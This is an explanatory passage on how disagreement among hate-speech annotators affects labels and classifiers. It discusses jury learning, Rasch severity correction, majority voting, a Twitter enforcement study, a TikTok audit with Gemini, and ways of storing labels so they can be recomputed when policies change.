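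Suppose the predictions for the rental post match the ten answers above and the jury has five seats. If country A gets four seats and country B gets one, every possible jury will call the post hateful. If country B gets four seats and country A gets one, 48% of possible juries will call it hateful, so the verdict will narrowly be "not hateful".

Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries. Non-White people had 2.9 times the representation on these juries that they had among the dataset's annotators, and using the juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The choice of jury therefore matters, but the result can't show that the new decisions were better, because there was no neutral answer to check them against. The model's predicted votes were off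 by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

A jury makes the team's choice visible, so others can object to it. The method works only if the dataset records the relevant traits and includes enough annotators with each.

### A scale that corrects for strictness

Some annotators call a post hateful more readily than others. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, correct for this with Rasch measurement, a method that also suits exams in which some examiners mark more harshly than others. For a single yes-or-no question, the formula is:

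log(p / (1 − p)) = hatefulness of the post − severity of the annotator

Here p is the probability that the annotator calls the post hateful. A severe annotator is less likely to call a post hateful, just as a severe examiner gives lower marks. If a post's hatefulness equals the annotator's severity, p is 50%.

Suppose labels on many other posts show that annotators in country A have a severity of −1 and those in country B have a severity of 1. The hatefulness score that best fits six "hateful" answers out of ten is about 0.5. At that score, the formula predicts that 82% of annotators in country A and 38% in country B will call the post hateful, which is close to the actual four out of five and two out of five. A difference in strictness is therefore enough to explain the split. The same six votes would have given a score of about −0.6 if all ten annotators had come from country A, and about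 1.4 if all ten had come from country B.

The full version replaces the yes-or-no question with ten rated questions about matters such as insult, violence and genocide. It also subtracts one term for how hard it is to score highly on each question and another for the step from one rating to the next. The resulting scale runs from support for genocide, through neutral comments, to messages of support for a group.

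The team can tell a severe annotator from one who happened to receive mild posts only if the annotators' posts overlap. Kennedy and colleagues had 11,143 American crowd workers label 50,070 comments. Each worker rated 20 comments that a few other people also rated, plus 6 from a shared reference set.

Under this approach, each annotator needs to be consistent, but a low kappa is not necessarily a problem, because annotators with different severities should give different answers.

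The correction assumes that annotators differ mainly in strictness. With the same ten people, the rental post's score depends only on how many called it hateful. The score would still be 0.5 if all five people in country B and only one in country A had called it hateful, even though that split would suggest the two countries understood the post differently. To help remove workers who gave poor-quality labels, Kennedy and colleagues measured how well each worker fitted the model. In an international project, the same check might remove people whose culture leads them to read posts differently.

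### Majority voting at the border between hateful and offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines how majority labels affect a classifier. It uses HateXplain, in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Of 950 disputed test posts, 405 (42.6%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so the annotators agreed that the post was harmful but disagreed on whether it was hate speech.

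The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators.

| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Gap in points | Confidence when wrong at the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 | 0.71 |
| Soft | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 | 0.65 |
| Separate for each annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 | 0.50 |

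The paper concludes that better training can't recover what a majority vote discards. The accuracy figures don't really support this, because they measure how often the model matched the majority label, even on disputed posts. When two annotators choose one label and the third chooses another, the annotators match the majority only two thirds of the time on average. The model matches it 58% of the time on these posts, about nine points below the annotators. On unanimous posts, where the annotators always match the majority, the model is 20 points below them. So most of the 22-point gap between the model's accuracy on unanimous and disputed posts would probably exist however the team had combined the labels.

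The confidence results are more useful. The model trained on majority labels had fairly high confidence even when it misclassified a border post, so a platform relying on that score wouldn't know to have a person check the post. The model with separate outputs had lower confidence, though averaging many predictions tends to lower confidence anyway.

That model's poor accuracy seems to conflict with the results on Gab. The most likely reason is the amount of data, since the Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while the HateXplain test required only 50 per annotator.

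The researchers also checked whether annotators were misreading posts. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words they based their decisions on, and in 73% of the pairs who disagreed about a border post, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. This suggests that many of them noticed the same words but applied different thresholds. The overlap doesn't rule out mistakes, and an earlier review had found many doubtful labels in this dataset.

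The paper recommends replacing the labels with a harm scale, such as 1 to 5, sending uncertain posts to human reviewers, and recruiting annotators from the communities that posts target. It says those annotators need fair pay, warnings and psychological support. The researchers didn't test any of these changes. They also couldn't tell cultural differences from personal ones, because each post had three annotators and the researchers had no information about the annotators' backgrounds. A scale would record how serious each annotator thinks a post is, but a platform would still have to decide whether to remove a post rated 3.

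### How the newer methods perform

In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report on a competition for models that learn from disagreement between annotators. Fifteen teams predicted soft labels, individual annotators' answers or both. The 2023 edition included hate speech and misogyny, but the 2025 tasks covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another.

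The irony task is the closest to moderation because it used short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. 506 people labeled them. The winning system's soft labels were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every post the same answer. When predicting individual annotators' answers, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The gains were larger for sarcasm, where the winner reduced the average error by about a third.

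The best systems were large language models that were given examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Adding the annotator's age, gender or other traits made almost no difference to the winning system, though nationality and ethnicity did help one of the smaller models. So a team that wants to predict how someone will label a post should probably collect more of that person's labels before collecting more demographic data.

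Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether these methods work for new people. A platform entering a new country would need them to work for people there, so it should collect labels in that country until someone tests this.

### One answer or several

People who run moderation systems usually want one answer for each post, because a platform has to leave it up or take it down and the user should be able to find out which rule it broke. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI so treat inconsistent labels as errors to fix. They held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote unclear instructions. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged any post whose label didn't match the model's prediction. If more than 30% of a random sample of flagged posts were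 mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged posts.

Critics reply that a single answer hides whose values it reflects. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting discriminates against some demographic groups and typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The claim about a default perspective is too general, because the largest group of annotators depends on where the team recruits. For example, nearly half of the crowd workers for one English dataset were from Venezuela. But the critics' objection about hidden values is sound, since users rarely know who the annotators were.

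The case for using a single label is strongest when the guideline already determines the answer. If the guideline defines keeping people out of housing as an attack, the four people who labelled the rental post "not hateful" made a mistake, wherever they live. Preserving their labels as a different perspective would train the classifier to contradict the rule.

The critics are right when the guideline doesn't settle the question, or settles it only with a vague word like "demeaning". In such cases the six people in the majority are in effect making policy, though nobody chose them to do so. The platform should decide these cases openly, after looking at how the groups differ. The critics are also right about descriptive annotation, which is meant to capture disagreement.

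A platform should therefore make one decision for each place where it enforces a rule, but keep every annotator's answer and publish the method that combined them. This requires little more than storing the final label, and it lets an auditor check whether a different method would have changed the decision.

### Tests before release

Before using a dataset or a classifier, a team should run at least four tests, with the pass marks set in advance.

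| Test | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within and between cultural groups | Give the same few hundred posts to panels in each country | People agree within countries but much less between them |
| Agreement by category | Calculate kappa and raw agreement for each label | A good overall score hides a category with a very low one |
| Error by target group | Count missed attacks and false alarms for each group | The classifier misses more attacks on one group, or flags harmless posts that mention it |
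| Fresh content from each country | Label a random sample of recent posts and score the classifier on it | One country's score is far below the others' |

A combined score for all countries can't replace the last test, because a classifier that works well in the largest country could fail in the rest without lowering that score much.

### A day of tweets

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* applies several of these tests to real tweets. It uses tweets from the same day as *HateDay*, with 45,000 for each of the eight languages and four countries. Three native or near-native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy that day. Every batch of 2,500 tweets contained four hidden test items, and annotators who missed any had to redo the batch. The lead researcher then reviewed every tweet that any annotator had labelled hateful.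 This made the labels more uniform but gave one person considerable influence over them in all eight languages.

Kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. It was 0.42 for English tweets from anywhere in the world but between 0.50 and 0.64 for tweets from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Posts may be easier to judge when they all come from one country, but the difference could also be due to the annotators, who were different for each set of tweets.

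Scores varied even more by category. Across the eight languages, average kappa was 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, even though raw agreement was above 97% for both.

When the researchers tested classifiers on these tweets, no cut-off caught most of the hate without also flagging many harmless posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released after the tweets were posted, found much of the hate but also raised many false alarms. The classifiers were better at ranking, and about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A platform could therefore use them to choose posts for people to review, but the number of moderators needed would vary by language. In a simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the engagement with hateful German tweets. Arabic needed at least ten times as many, because of both the volume of tweets and the classifier's performance.

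The study also found that about 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared five months later, compared with 56% of scams and 50% of adult content. Users probably deleted some of these tweets themselves. After accounting for other differences between tweets, the researchers found that violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate. So a detailed category in a platform's policy can make little difference to what the platform removes.

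Each set of annotators in this study labelled different tweets, so the results can't show whether people in different countries would agree about the same ones. The random sample of 30,000 Portuguese tweets contained only 32 hateful ones, too few to compare errors by target group. For that comparison, a team has to add posts that are likely to be hateful, as Kennedy and colleagues did. It should record each post's chance of selection so that it can later weight the results to match ordinary traffic.

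### An audit of TikTok in three countries

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) used a model to compare harmful content across countries. They set up accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos by scrolling and by searching in the local language for terms such as "casino" and "drugs".

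The researchers first checked how far they could trust the model. Two native speakers in each country judged 100 videos against 13 categories based on TikTok's guidelines, then settled their disagreements together. Of the four models tested against these labels, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when given eight still frames, the description and a transcript.

| | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
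| Kappa between the two annotators | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Kappa between Gemini and the settled labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Share of Gemini's flags that were right | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Share of harmful videos Gemini found | 33% | 60% | 51% |

Gemini's kappa was about 70% of the annotators' kappa in each country. Saffari and Pierri conclude that the French labels were less reliable, not that the model was worse at French content. This is plausible, but the French sample contained only about 20 harmful videos, and the confidence interval for Gemini's kappa on that sample is 0.03 to 0.52. Saffari and Pierri also treat the annotators' kappa as a ceiling for the model, which isn't strictly correct. Labels that two annotators settle together may be better than either annotator's first answers, so a model could agree with the settled labels more than the annotators first agreed with each other.

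Gemini then labelled a sample of about 5,200 videos. It flagged as harmful about 23% of the videos shown to French accounts during ordinary scrolling, and 28% to 49% of those shown to Italian accounts, depending on age. Across the three countries, it flagged 35% to 56% of the videos returned by searches.

Some of Italy's lead could come from Gemini finding a larger share of the harmful videos there. Saffari and Pierri therefore corrected the combined results for scrolling and searching. For example, if Gemini flags 30 of 100 French videos, about 15 of those are harmful. Gemini finds a third of the harmful French videos, so the true number is about 45. After this correction, Italy still had the highest rate for the three younger ages, but France overtook it for the 40-year-old accounts. Differences in Gemini's errors between countries can therefore change their ranking. The correction is uncertain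 because it relies on the same small samples.

The category labels were less reliable than the verdicts on whether a video was harmful. When Gemini and the settled labels both called a video harmful, they agreed on its main category in only 15 of 52 cases. Many mismatches were between closely related categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive content. This weakens the study's finding that sexually suggestive videos account for most of Italy's lead. Gemini also refused to judge about 1% of videos, most often those from searches about nudity, so teams should count refusals separately for each category.

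### Keeping labels usable when the rules change

Passing these tests shows that labels work under one version of a policy, and policies change, as Meta's did in 2025. To avoid starting again, a team can store the annotators' answers separately from the final label. A record for the rental post might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Post | The text, date and country, with any context the annotators saw |
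| Answers | Each annotator's answer to every question, with a pseudonym and country |
| Group and conduct | Refugees; a call to exclude them from housing |
| Instructions | Guideline version 4, with a dated copy of the policy |
| Combining rule | Majority vote in each country |
| Final label | Hateful in country A, not hateful in country B |

If a model gave some of the answers, the record should also include its exact version and prompt.

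The team's next step depends on the change. If a law removes refugees from its list of protected groups, software can recalculate the final labels from the stored answers. If the law adds a new test, such as whether a post names an individual, annotators have to answer that question, but only for posts whose label could change. A new definition of an existing term is the hardest case, because the old answers may no longer mean the same thing. As with MemeMind, also relabelling a sample under the old definition would show how much of the change in labels is due to the new one.

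Two analyses of tweets from the same day in 2022 suggest how much a definition can matter. *HateDay*, which counted attacks on political groups as hateful, found that 1.7% of tweets from India were hateful. The enforcement study, which applied Twitter's policy and didn't count such attacks, found 0.56%. Kenya's figure was about 0.2% in both. The samples weren't identical, but the definition is probably the main reason for the difference in India. A team that had recorded each tweet's target could recalculate the rate under either definition.

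After any change, the team should relabel the test set first and score the existing classifier on it. If the score barely moves, the classifier may not need retraining.

Relabelling also requires the posts themselves. The enforcement study published tweet IDs without the text, to comply with the platform's terms, and Saffari and Pierri plan to release video IDs without the videos. A fifth of the hateful tweets had disappeared within five months, so anyone relabelling them from the IDs would be missing many of the most relevant ones. Where the law and the platform's terms allow, a team should keep its own secure copy of the content and set a date for deleting it.
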